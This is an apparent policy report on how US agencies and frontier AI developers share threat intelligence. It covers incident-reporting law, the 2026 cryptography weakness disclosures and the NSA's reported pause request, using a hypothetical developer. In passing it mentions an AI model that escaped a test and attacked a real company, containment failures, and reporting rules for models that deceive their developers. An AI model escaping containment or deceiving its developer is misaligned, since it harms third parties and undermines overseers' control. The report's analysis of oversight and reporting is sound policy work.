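Investigators have powers that a company lacks. If Larkfield traces an intruder to a rented server in Ohio, the hosting company will probably refuse to tell it who paid the bill. If Larkfield reports the intrusion, the FBI can get the records with a subpoena or a warrant. It might then find files from two other AI developers on the server and warn both companies, which may not know that anyone has broken in. The utility in Littleton likewise learned of its intruders from an FBI call.

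The FBI can also make a warning more believable. If Larkfield's abuse team phones a small chemical company to say that Chinese hackers are in its network, the person who answers may suspect a scam. A call from the local FBI office is easier to check.

There is little public evidence of the FBI's dealings with AI developers. Hugging Face's report is the clearest case of an AI company contacting the FBI about an intrusion, and the bureau declined to comment on it. Google said it quickly referred a case to law enforcement after finding that an engineer had taken AI trade secrets. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with stealing them for a Chinese firm. The only other evidence is the June 2026 presidential memo on building ties with developers and the distillation advisory covered in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

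There is no public example of the FBI warning a frontier developer about an intruder in its network. Such warnings would normally stay private, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that none were given. The bureau could still publish a yearly count of its warnings to AI companies without naming the companies.

A company that reports an unknown attacker to the FBI may be starting a criminal investigation of a business partner, as the Hugging Face case showed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A developer whose own model has escaped a test may also hesitate to call the FBI, because it would be reporting itself to criminal investigators.

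### When reporting is compulsory

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but its main reporting requirement has not yet taken effect. Companies it covers will have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline for finishing them. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

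It is uncertain whether the rule will cover AI developers. AI is not one of the government's critical infrastructure sectors, but information technology is. The 2024 proposal would have covered most companies above a certain size in these sectors, so it would probably have covered large AI developers. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope. The final text is not public, and the law firm Wiley wrote in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that it is unclear how far CISA changed the proposal.

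California's frontier AI law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report incidents and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee them.

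These deadlines matter less than the definition of a critical safety incident. California, New York and Illinois all use the same one, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The fourth, which is unrelated to espionage, covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

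The table shows what would happen if a foreign service copied the weights of Larkfield's best model but nobody had yet used them to hurt anyone.

| Rule | Must Larkfield report the theft? | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal critical infrastructure law | Not yet; probably, if the final rule covers Larkfield | CISA | 72 hours |
| California's frontier AI law | No | Office of Emergency Services, if someone were injured | 15 days |
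| New York's RAISE Act | No | The state, if someone were injured | 72 hours |

If Larkfield had kept the thief from getting in, none of the three would require a report. The 2024 federal proposal covered incidents that caused substantial damage or loss, or unauthorized access by certain routes, but it did not cover failed attempts. Leaving them out is sensible for ordinary attacks, since a large company blocks thousands a day. But a skilled intelligence service's failed attempt to bribe an engineer or enter through Corvane would be one of the most useful things Larkfield could tell other developers about.

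A planned rule would also require federal contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information to report breaches within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). The rule could apply to a developer that works for an agency, but it might not cover a breach in which only the developer's own research was stolen.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the act treats the theft of model weights as a serious breach in itself and gives signatories five days to report it. An American developer that has signed the code could therefore have to report a theft to EU regulators before any law required it to tell the US federal government.

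The American rules would not have covered most of the real incidents either. OpenAI's 2023 breach did not involve model weights or injuries, so the state laws would not have applied, and the federal proposal would have applied only if the stolen forum posts amounted to a substantial loss. The federal law requires reports from the organization whose systems are attacked. In the Claude campaign, those organizations were the 30 targets, so Anthropic would not have had to report what it saw.

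California decided that the Hugging Face incident did not meet its reporting threshold, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought this was less clear, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the hardest part of the definition to meet was proof of a higher catastrophic risk. They also objected more broadly, and persuasively, that a company may need a full investigation to find out whether its model deceived it, even though a reporting law exists to start such investigations.

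California might also not forward a report it receives. According to the legal text published by Counsel Stack, the state's attorney general or its emergency office may send reports to the federal government but does not have to. The state has no way to intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages and little experience of catching spies. If a report about stolen model weights arrived on the fifteenth day and the state held it for another week, the FBI would start about three weeks late.

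The federal government's framework for the most capable models has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Companies saw the final version at an August meeting but were not allowed to photograph it, so some have been working from memory.

### The price of speaking up

Disclosure can bring legal trouble. After OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident, a letter covered by MLex cited "facts already in the public record" to argue that the company may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. A coalition that included the advocacy group ARI asked the White House to investigate the incident, including whether the reporting mechanisms were adequate. Both the letter and the request may be justified, but a rival's lawyers could conclude from them that saying nothing is safer. Arnold and Llerena warn that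 under a voluntary system, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't.

Concealing failures can also protect a developer's reputation, since a customer comparing developers on their public records could easily choose the one that hid the most. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures when KQED wrote about the breach in July, and Meta followed within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED pointed out that silence from the others did not mean that nothing had happened.

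These are reasons to be careful about publishing, but much weaker reasons not to tell the FBI or CISA privately. Companies that report voluntarily to CISA can ask for protection from public-records requests, and the 2022 law will prevent compulsory reports from being used as grounds for a lawsuit. A private report doesn't itself make the company's name public, though it can still lead to difficult questions from investigators, and no agency can promise that the report will never leak.

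Customers' privacy is a better reason for limiting what companies report, though it applies mainly to misuse. Larkfield can report a break-in on its own network without revealing what any customer typed. Reporting a suspected spy's account means handing over someone's conversations, and the company may be wrong about who that person is. It makes sense for the law to require companies to report break-ins but give them more discretion over reporting customers.

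When a developer doesn't report an intrusion, the harm falls mostly on other companies. If Larkfield discovers the intruder who came in through Corvane, closes the account and tells nobody, its own network is safe again, but the intruder can still target Corvane's other customers, possibly including another AI developer.

Early warnings matter more when a developer's defenses are weak. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, December 2026) covered a report that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic below the third of five levels on a RAND scale for protecting AI models. A developer rated that low may not notice a skilled intruder, and its best chance of catching one could be a description of how that intruder got into a competitor.

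According to The Next Web, OpenAI once fought California's law but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face incident. A company that has already disclosed its failures has an interest in making its rivals do the same, but the request is still a good one. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft even if nobody has been hurt. To keep the burden low, they suggest that a company could send a short notice first and the details once it has dealt with the emergency. Larkfield's notice might read, "Someone used a supplier's account to reach our research systems. We are checking what they took." That would be enough for the FBI to start asking which other developers use the same supplier.

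## The cryptography findings that Anthropic and OpenAI took to the government

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about undisclosed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. The government needed this information from the companies, the reverse of the Corvane example, in which Larkfield needed information from the government.

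### What a weakness in encryption is

Cryptography uses mathematical procedures and secret keys to hide information. It protects bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks and city power grids (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Much of it depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. For example, multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding those two factors from 3,233 takes longer. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of factoring numbers hundreds of digits long. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different one-way calculation and needs shorter keys.

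No one has proved that these calculations are hard to reverse. Cryptographers trust them because people have tried for decades to find a fast way to reverse them and failed. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut that makes reversing them easier than cryptographers thought. Unlike the software flaws that Gold Eagle handles, it affects every program that uses the method, however well written the code is. Everyone usually has to switch to another method, which takes years.

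An attack can be important to cryptographers but too slow for a thief to use. The best known attack on a common 256-bit elliptic curve takes an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose Larkfield's model finds one that takes 2¹⁰⁰. That is roughly 270 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken. But a million machines, each performing a trillion steps a second, would still need about 40,000 years. The attack would still be a concern because someone might improve it.

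The news alone can help an attacker do so. If Larkfield announced only that a certain curve had a weakness, a foreign developer would know which problem to give its own models and that the effort could succeed. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, a White House executive order from June 2026, describes this risk in connection with quantum computers. If a foreign service recorded Larkfield's research plans this year, an upgrade next year wouldn't protect them. So there are good reasons both to warn people early and to tell them very little.

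The replacements already exist in NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand even a future quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI said these standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

### The sequence of events

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Developers tell the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about rapid progress in the relevant mathematics | Unnamed sources |
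| October | Anthropic pauses its AI cryptography research | One unnamed source |
| November | Google does the same | Unnamed sources |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards | Published research |
| December 2 | The NSA urges a faster switch to those standards; three agencies confirm that AI companies disclosed discoveries | Public statements |
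| December 3 | Britain's cyber agency confirms a new discovery | Official, on the record |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI announce that they found the weaknesses | Public statement |
| December 6 | Axios reports that officials asked developers to pause; Reuters reports draft rules | Unnamed sources |
| December 8 | The NSA denies slowing technology | Public statement |

The NSA addressed its December 2 warning to the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks. In a release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency attributed the discoveries to companies that had come forward to "responsibly disclose" them. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto that such a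 warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

Also on December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Upgrading can be urgent even without an immediate threat, because replacing cryptography takes so long, but many readers thought the messages contradicted each other. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) said the messages left even security experts struggling to judge the danger. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

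Anthropic's paper of November 30 added to the confusion because it concerned the new standards, whereas the secret findings concern methods already in wide use. Independent cryptographers judged the published attack impractical, and NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguished the undisclosed discovery from the paper more clearly. He told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid", affected algorithms currently in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the paper. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

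No government or developer has named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the best outside guesses. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that someone had broken P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language, also suspected 256-bit curves, based on the methods the NSA had flagged in its guidance. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Prince had received a briefing, but his advice could be just a precaution.

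### The reported request to pause

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the fullest account of the private talks. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked the companies to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and finish it.

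It isn't clear how these talks relate to the weaknesses that the companies later announced. A developer could have told the NSA in July that its models were improving, then found a specific weakness in September. The companies said they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding their exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't check that claim.

VandeHei was unsure whether every company had paused. Two people told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had, at the NSA's request. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, the agency had also shown the companies proposed rules that would:

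- require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry
- limit customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms
- give the NSA a first look at significant code-breaking results.

Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Several news organizations reported parts of the story separately. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, credits The Information with the news that OpenAI had held back and The New York Times with the NSA's role. The reports agree on the main point, so the request probably happened, although they may share sources.

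OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming it publicly. On a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called code-breaking a special case in which the government had rightly decided that it controls "who sees what when". He did not describe a particular request.

In its December 8 statement about foreign spies, the NSA denied slowing technology but did not address the request, as DiMolfetta noted. The agency could believe its denial and still have asked three companies to stop one line of research. It also did not comment on the proposed rules.

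### What each side gained

If VandeHei's account is right, the government had months to prepare before the public knew. Officials were able to brief Britain, write guidance and have eight large companies ready to endorse it. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the developers had expected.

The NSA may also have gained a method it can use, since it breaks codes as well as making them. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is slight evidence that it didn't, but the NSA might not have told its British partner what it knew. Either way, the agency urged its most sensitive users to move to stronger cryptography. If it had cared only about reading other people's messages, it would have had little reason to draw attention to the weaknesses.

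The developers got a say in what the government disclosed and when. They also got a public warning backed by the NSA's authority. All three companies welcomed the warning, according to VandeHei. A bank that ignored Anthropic's advice to replace its encryption might act on a warning from the NSA.

There is no public sign that the developers got intelligence in return. Suppose the NSA asked Larkfield to stop its research because China might steal it. Larkfield would want to know whether the agency had intercepted a plan to enter its network or was only being cautious. If there was a plan, Larkfield should search for an intruder that night. An unexplained request to stop would limit how much dangerous material could be stolen, but it wouldn't help Larkfield identify who was trying to steal it.

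Some evidence suggests that the disclosures will improve security, though most of the new commitments are still only plans. Anthropic and OpenAI had been several years away from switching to the new standards, and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, have also sped up their switch, Geo News reported. NIST is preparing earlier dates for retiring the old methods. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse said about 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption.

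### Who was left out

A few large companies learned more than everyone else. Cloudflare received a briefing, but Valsorda, whose library protects a great deal of software, drew conclusions from a public document. The extra information helps big cloud providers choose which systems to upgrade first, while a small company that makes hospital software has to guess or upgrade everything at once.

Independent cryptographers could have explained the risk to the public. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk publicly. He also thinks NIST should speak for the government, since many cryptographers distrust the NSA. NIST published a statement, but it did not clearly address the undisclosed findings.

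At least one close ally, Britain, appears to have received real information, though Martin's report doesn't specify when. Asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred the questions to the NSA. It is unclear which other allies the United States told.

The public heard about the danger before learning how serious it was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and a US official eventually told Axios that people didn't need to hoard food. Soghoian is more concerned that frightened organizations will rush their upgrades and knock important systems offline.

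Officials could have avoided some of this confusion by explaining on December 2 that the secret findings had nothing to do with Anthropic's paper. They had good reason to hide the algorithms, but Whitehouse gave that explanation a day later without revealing anything an attacker could use.

### From warnings to instructions

A developer that reports a dangerous finding should expect some advice, which might include an NSA request to delay publication or move files to a more secure computer. Asking the developer to stop looking for further weaknesses goes well beyond that, and a clearance requirement would let the government decide which of the company's scientists could do the research.

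One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Suppose a Dutch mathematician at Larkfield directs the model that finds the shortcut. If Larkfield reports the result and the government classifies it, she could lose access to her own notes within days, and the company would have to continue without the person who understands the result best.

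The legal basis for such rules is unclear. Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography. Larkfield could presumably refuse an informal request, but the NSA also decides which models count as "covered" and buys models for its own use, so refusing could hurt the company.

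Even voluntary measures become hard to distinguish from compulsory ones. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The NSA's draft rules reportedly limit the same kind of use. The companies may have wanted these safeguards anyway, or they may have been acting on the agency's wishes.

The greatest risk to future sharing is that an honest report puts a company at a disadvantage. If Larkfield reports its shortcut early and has to stop for two months, a rival that tells nobody can keep working. Next time, Larkfield might finish the research before calling the NSA, or avoid testing its models on cryptography. The government would then lose the early notice that made the exchange valuable. Whether the 2015 Act protects such a report matters less if the company mainly fears being asked to stop work.

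### Was quiet coordination the right choice?

VandeHei considers the government's handling of the findings smart and proactive. The talks stayed secret for months, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the weaknesses in that time. A pause also makes sense for security, because spies can't steal an attack that nobody has worked out. This argument is strong when developers' defenses may not keep out a skilled intelligence service.

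Soghoian thinks the restrictions will fail because foreign companies can do the same research, and "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". In the 1990s, the government tried and failed to control advanced encryption programs. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts also thought research controls would harm national security. Anthropic and OpenAI hinted at the same objection in their joint statement, which cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

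The timing supports the critics. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern general ability, and Chinese developers may be further behind in cryptography. Still, replacing the world's encryption will take years, so a pause can't cover the whole transition unless the American lead is much longer than 90 days. The pause also deprives defenders of research that could show them which encryption methods to replace first.

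A short pause could be worthwhile if the developers used it to secure their results and the government used it to prepare a warning. But nobody outside the arrangement can tell whether this happened. VandeHei, who approves of the outcome, compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. There is no published standard for when the NSA may ask for a pause, how long one may last or who can overrule it. A developer could complain to the Super Intelligence Force or the National Cyber Director, but Jay Clayton currently leads both and also oversees the NSA as Director of National Intelligence.

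The government could fix much of this without revealing any mathematics. It could put each request in writing, with a reason and an end date, and have cleared cryptographers from outside the NSA review any extension. It could also publish the number of requests each year. Before reporting a finding, Larkfield would know how long its researchers might have to stop work, and its Dutch mathematician could find out whether she would be allowed to return to hers.

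## What AI developers say they need and have received

Developers were asking the government for intelligence well before the NSA reportedly asked them to pause their cryptography research. When the White House invited proposals for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, leading companies replied by describing the warnings and help they wanted. They have since refined those requests, but have disclosed much less about what the government gave them.

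### The requests of 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked for classified and unclassified channels between developers and the intelligence agencies, modeled on ISACs. The channels would carry ordinary warnings about hackers and anything either side noticed about malicious use of AI models. Six months later, Anthropic discovered hackers using Claude against about 30 organizations, an example of the malicious use these channels would cover. The company also wanted faster security clearances for industry staff and regular work with agencies in the Five Eyes countries to monitor adversaries' capabilities.

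Anthropic also asked the government to make adversaries' AI development a top priority for intelligence collection. This would help officials judge how good Chinese models are becoming and enforce export controls, which Anthropic supports. But it wouldn't necessarily give Anthropic warning of an imminent break-in. Mitch and colleagues addressed that need more directly by recommending a review of how threats to the labs themselves rank among intelligence priorities.

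A week after Anthropic's submission, Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, proposed a single "front door" to the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department. Companies of any size could join voluntarily. They would receive classified intelligence on threats, including economic espionage by China, and the government would protect the information they shared in return.

OpenAI proposed this as part of a larger bargain, in which participants would also get an easier route to government contracts and relief from state AI laws. The submission is therefore weak evidence of how much OpenAI valued the intelligence, because a company that mainly wanted relief from state laws also had reason to ask for intelligence.

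Google focused instead on strengthening cyber defense by expanding two industry groups, the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI, according to TelecomTalk's *US Must Act Now to Protect AI Leadership and National Security*. Google may have felt less need to ask for classified briefings. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that Google and Microsoft already took part in classified sharing, so Anthropic and OpenAI were partly asking for what older rivals had.

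When the White House published its plan in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of the recommendations reflected Anthropic's submission. The plan recommended much of what the companies had asked for. Besides the AI-ISAC, it called for more intelligence collection on AI-related risks and more sharing of threat information with developers.

### Testimony and later proposals

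Five months later, Anthropic was still asking for better ways to share threat intelligence. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, called for "more robust channels" in a statement published by the House Committee on Homeland Security. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* reported that Graham told lawmakers that companies needed "good and quick and sensitive channels" for new information about AI threats, and ways to warn one another. The repeated request suggests that the plan had not yet changed much for Anthropic, although companies have little reason to tell Congress that they have enough help.

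OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan published in April 2026, is more specific about what the warnings should contain. OpenAI wanted to know about attackers' servers, tools, methods and targets, and how they get around a model's safeguards. It said this would help it detect misuse earlier and adjust its own safeguards. For example, if an agency learned that a hacking group was posing as security testers, OpenAI could look for users telling the same story.

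OpenAI wanted to use the government's existing channels for cyber defense, but also suggested that the government lead a new real-time hub for AI companies, cloud providers and others. The plan doesn't specify whether an existing body, such as CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, could run the hub. That month, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told an audience the company hoped to "build channels to share threat intelligence across sectors", according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). This implies that the cross-sector channels OpenAI wanted did not yet exist.

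Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, was warier of new institutions. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he told a House subcommittee in June that many developers already had voluntary channels with the government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that strengthening these would be faster than starting again. The Forum has an interest in this advice because it runs its own sharing channel, but the slow progress of the AI-ISAC supports his argument.

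Meserole also asked for clear guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency could become public. Meserole wanted the channels to favor a few meaningful signals over a large volume of data, something Automated Indicator Sharing had often failed to do.

| Request | Who made it | Situation in early December 2026 |
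|---|---|---|
| Classified channels to intelligence agencies | Anthropic, Lehane | The NSA says it works with the labs; the Senate's proposed pilot program is not law |
| Faster security clearances | Anthropic | The pilot could make more use of cleared employees, if Congress passes it |
| A single point of contact | Lehane | Developers still deal with several agencies |
| A real-time hub | OpenAI | Gold Eagle handles software flaws; the AI-ISAC has not opened |
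| Clear legal rules for sharing | Meserole | Congress has renewed the 2015 Act only for short periods |

### What the companies describe receiving

Graham credited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with testing Claude models before their release and giving Anthropic "critical information" about their implications for national security. Graham said this let the company release models faster and with more confidence. This is firsthand evidence of a benefit, but it came from testing Anthropic's own models, which can't reveal whether a foreign intelligence service plans to steal them. Graham was also asking Congress to establish the center in law, and so had a reason to praise its work.

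In the Claude espionage case, Anthropic's own monitoring prompted the investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Graham wrote that the company then coordinated with authorities "to gather actionable intelligence". This could mean that an agency gave Anthropic valuable information about the hackers, or only that they collected evidence together. If the first reading is right, this is a rare acknowledgment by a developer that government information helped it respond.

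In their requests, Graham, OpenAI and Meserole gave no example of a government warning that had led a developer to find an intruder, block a login or turn away a job applicant, or of one that had come too late. Secrecy could explain both omissions. If the NSA had told Larkfield about the stolen Corvane account, Larkfield couldn't describe the warning at a public hearing without alerting the foreign service. The companies may have been franker in private. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the House Homeland Security Committee a closed briefing.

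Developers also have commercial reasons not to complain publicly about late warnings. Doing so could annoy the NSA, which both buys and evaluates their models. Their silence therefore doesn't show whether they receive useful warnings often or hardly ever.

A developer could reveal more without exposing a source. Larkfield, for example, could report each year how many warnings agencies had sent it, how many contained something new, and how many had led it to block an account. These figures would be better evidence of the value of government intelligence than another request for better channels, which shows only that the company expects to benefit.

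The agencies' public statements are no more specific about results. In 2024, the NSA's Kristina Walter told The Washington Times that the agency's partners could do what they wanted with the information it gave them. If that applied to AI developers, Larkfield could warn Corvane without the permission it would need under the Senate's proposed pilot. But Walter was describing partnerships that were still forming.

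### What interviews and surveys add

In the most relevant interview study, Mitch and colleagues spoke to 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity field between January and March 2025. Relatively few of them worked at AI labs at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part because a new administration was arriving.

The interviews focused on which security measures the labs found hardest to implement and where the government could help. These questions are good for identifying unmet needs, but they don't measure how often past warnings were useful. The answers also predate the NSA's 2026 statements about working with the labs and the presidential memo on closer ties with developers.

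Some of the study's best-known complaints rest on few sources. The study supports those about unusable information and the number of contact points with an industry interview on March 12, 2025, and a 2015 report that predates the frontier AI industry. It supports the complaint about too much tactical data with an industry interview on the same date. These complaints may all be one person's views, though users of Automated Indicator Sharing made similar ones.

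The 2019 survey that Mitch and colleagues cite covered many more people but did not single out frontier developers. Only 15 to 18 percent of respondents named a government program as their primary source of threat intelligence. A secondary source can still be valuable. One warning a year from the NSA could matter more to Larkfield than a thousand indicators a day from a commercial supplier.

A more useful study could be small. Confidential interviews with the security chiefs of eight developers about the last five warnings each company received would produce 40 cases to compare.

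### Testing and vetting

The government could use secret intelligence to give developers some kinds of help without requiring them to read it. A red team is a group that imitates an attacker to find weaknesses in an organization's defenses. Mitch and colleagues point out that some government red teams use classified reports to copy the methods of Chinese and Russian services. Suppose the NSA knows from intercepted messages that a foreign service breaks in through suppliers' accounts. Its red team could try to enter Larkfield through Corvane, then show Larkfield's engineers what to fix without needing to explain why it started there.

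Government teams can also run longer tests than commercial ones, which lets them better imitate a spy who is prepared to wait. CISA's red team once spent eight months assessing a single federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months.

Developers might still refuse, because a red team could see trade secrets and customers' data, and the weaknesses it found might bring more government scrutiny. Mitch and colleagues suggest beginning with exercises in which the testers work openly alongside the company's defenders. They also warn that government red teams are in high demand and short of staff, and that CISA's teams lost people in early 2025.

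The same study recommends that the government help screen job applicants and monitor employees, drawing on existing programs such as those for transportation workers. This would help protect against impostors who apply for ordinary engineering jobs. Faster clearances mostly wouldn't, because clearance investigations examine only the few employees who will read secret reports. But wider screening would give the government information about thousands of people who never sought access to its secrets, so it would need strict limits on how agencies used the results.

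Outside help is of limited use if a company is unwilling to act. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of frontier labs who said the labs were lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow progress. OpenAI wrote in its 2026 plan that it was limiting staff access to sensitive material and improving its detection of unusual behavior. These measures would help it act on a warning about an insider, because its security team would have records to check.

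### Smaller and open-weight developers

OpenAI's proposed front door would have admitted start-ups, but existing arrangements favor large companies. Walter said in 2024 that the NSA would work with "those big frontier companies", and the Frontier Model Forum's six members are all major firms. A smaller developer could read public advisories, such as the one on distillation, and the FBI might call if it discovered a break-in.

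Agencies can reasonably start with the companies whose models are most worth stealing, but a small company can also hold something valuable, such as a new training method or a larger developer's data. An agency that chose its contacts by the size of their models would overlook Corvane, which trains no models but was the intruder's way into Larkfield.

### Disputes with the government

The dispute that led the Defense Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk is the clearest test of whether a quarrel can interrupt sharing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* dates the break to March. Axios reported in April that the dispute had complicated the introduction of Anthropic's new model in federal agencies, while OpenAI was briefing officials on its own cyber product. In late June, Anthropic was still "in limbo" with the government, according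 to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

Anthropic still gave the government information later that year, including its cryptography findings, but it is unclear whether the government sent Anthropic fewer warnings. A person who attended a closed briefing told CyberScoop that House members asked about the effects of the designation, but the article doesn't report an answer. The designation concerns what the department buys, so it would not in itself stop an NSA analyst from calling Anthropic about an intruder, though the analyst might hesitate to help a company that the department had publicly called a risk.

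A long dispute could also do harm indirectly. Contractors' employees generally hold clearances because their company does classified work. If Larkfield lost that work, its head of security could lose access to the reports on threats to the company. Larkfield could also become ineligible for the Senate's pilot.

Congress could prevent this by requiring agencies to keep warning a developer about threats during a contract dispute, and by letting a few of the developer's employees keep their clearances so they can receive the warnings. The department could still refuse to buy Larkfield's models, but it would have no good reason to withhold a warning about a foreign spy in Larkfield's network.
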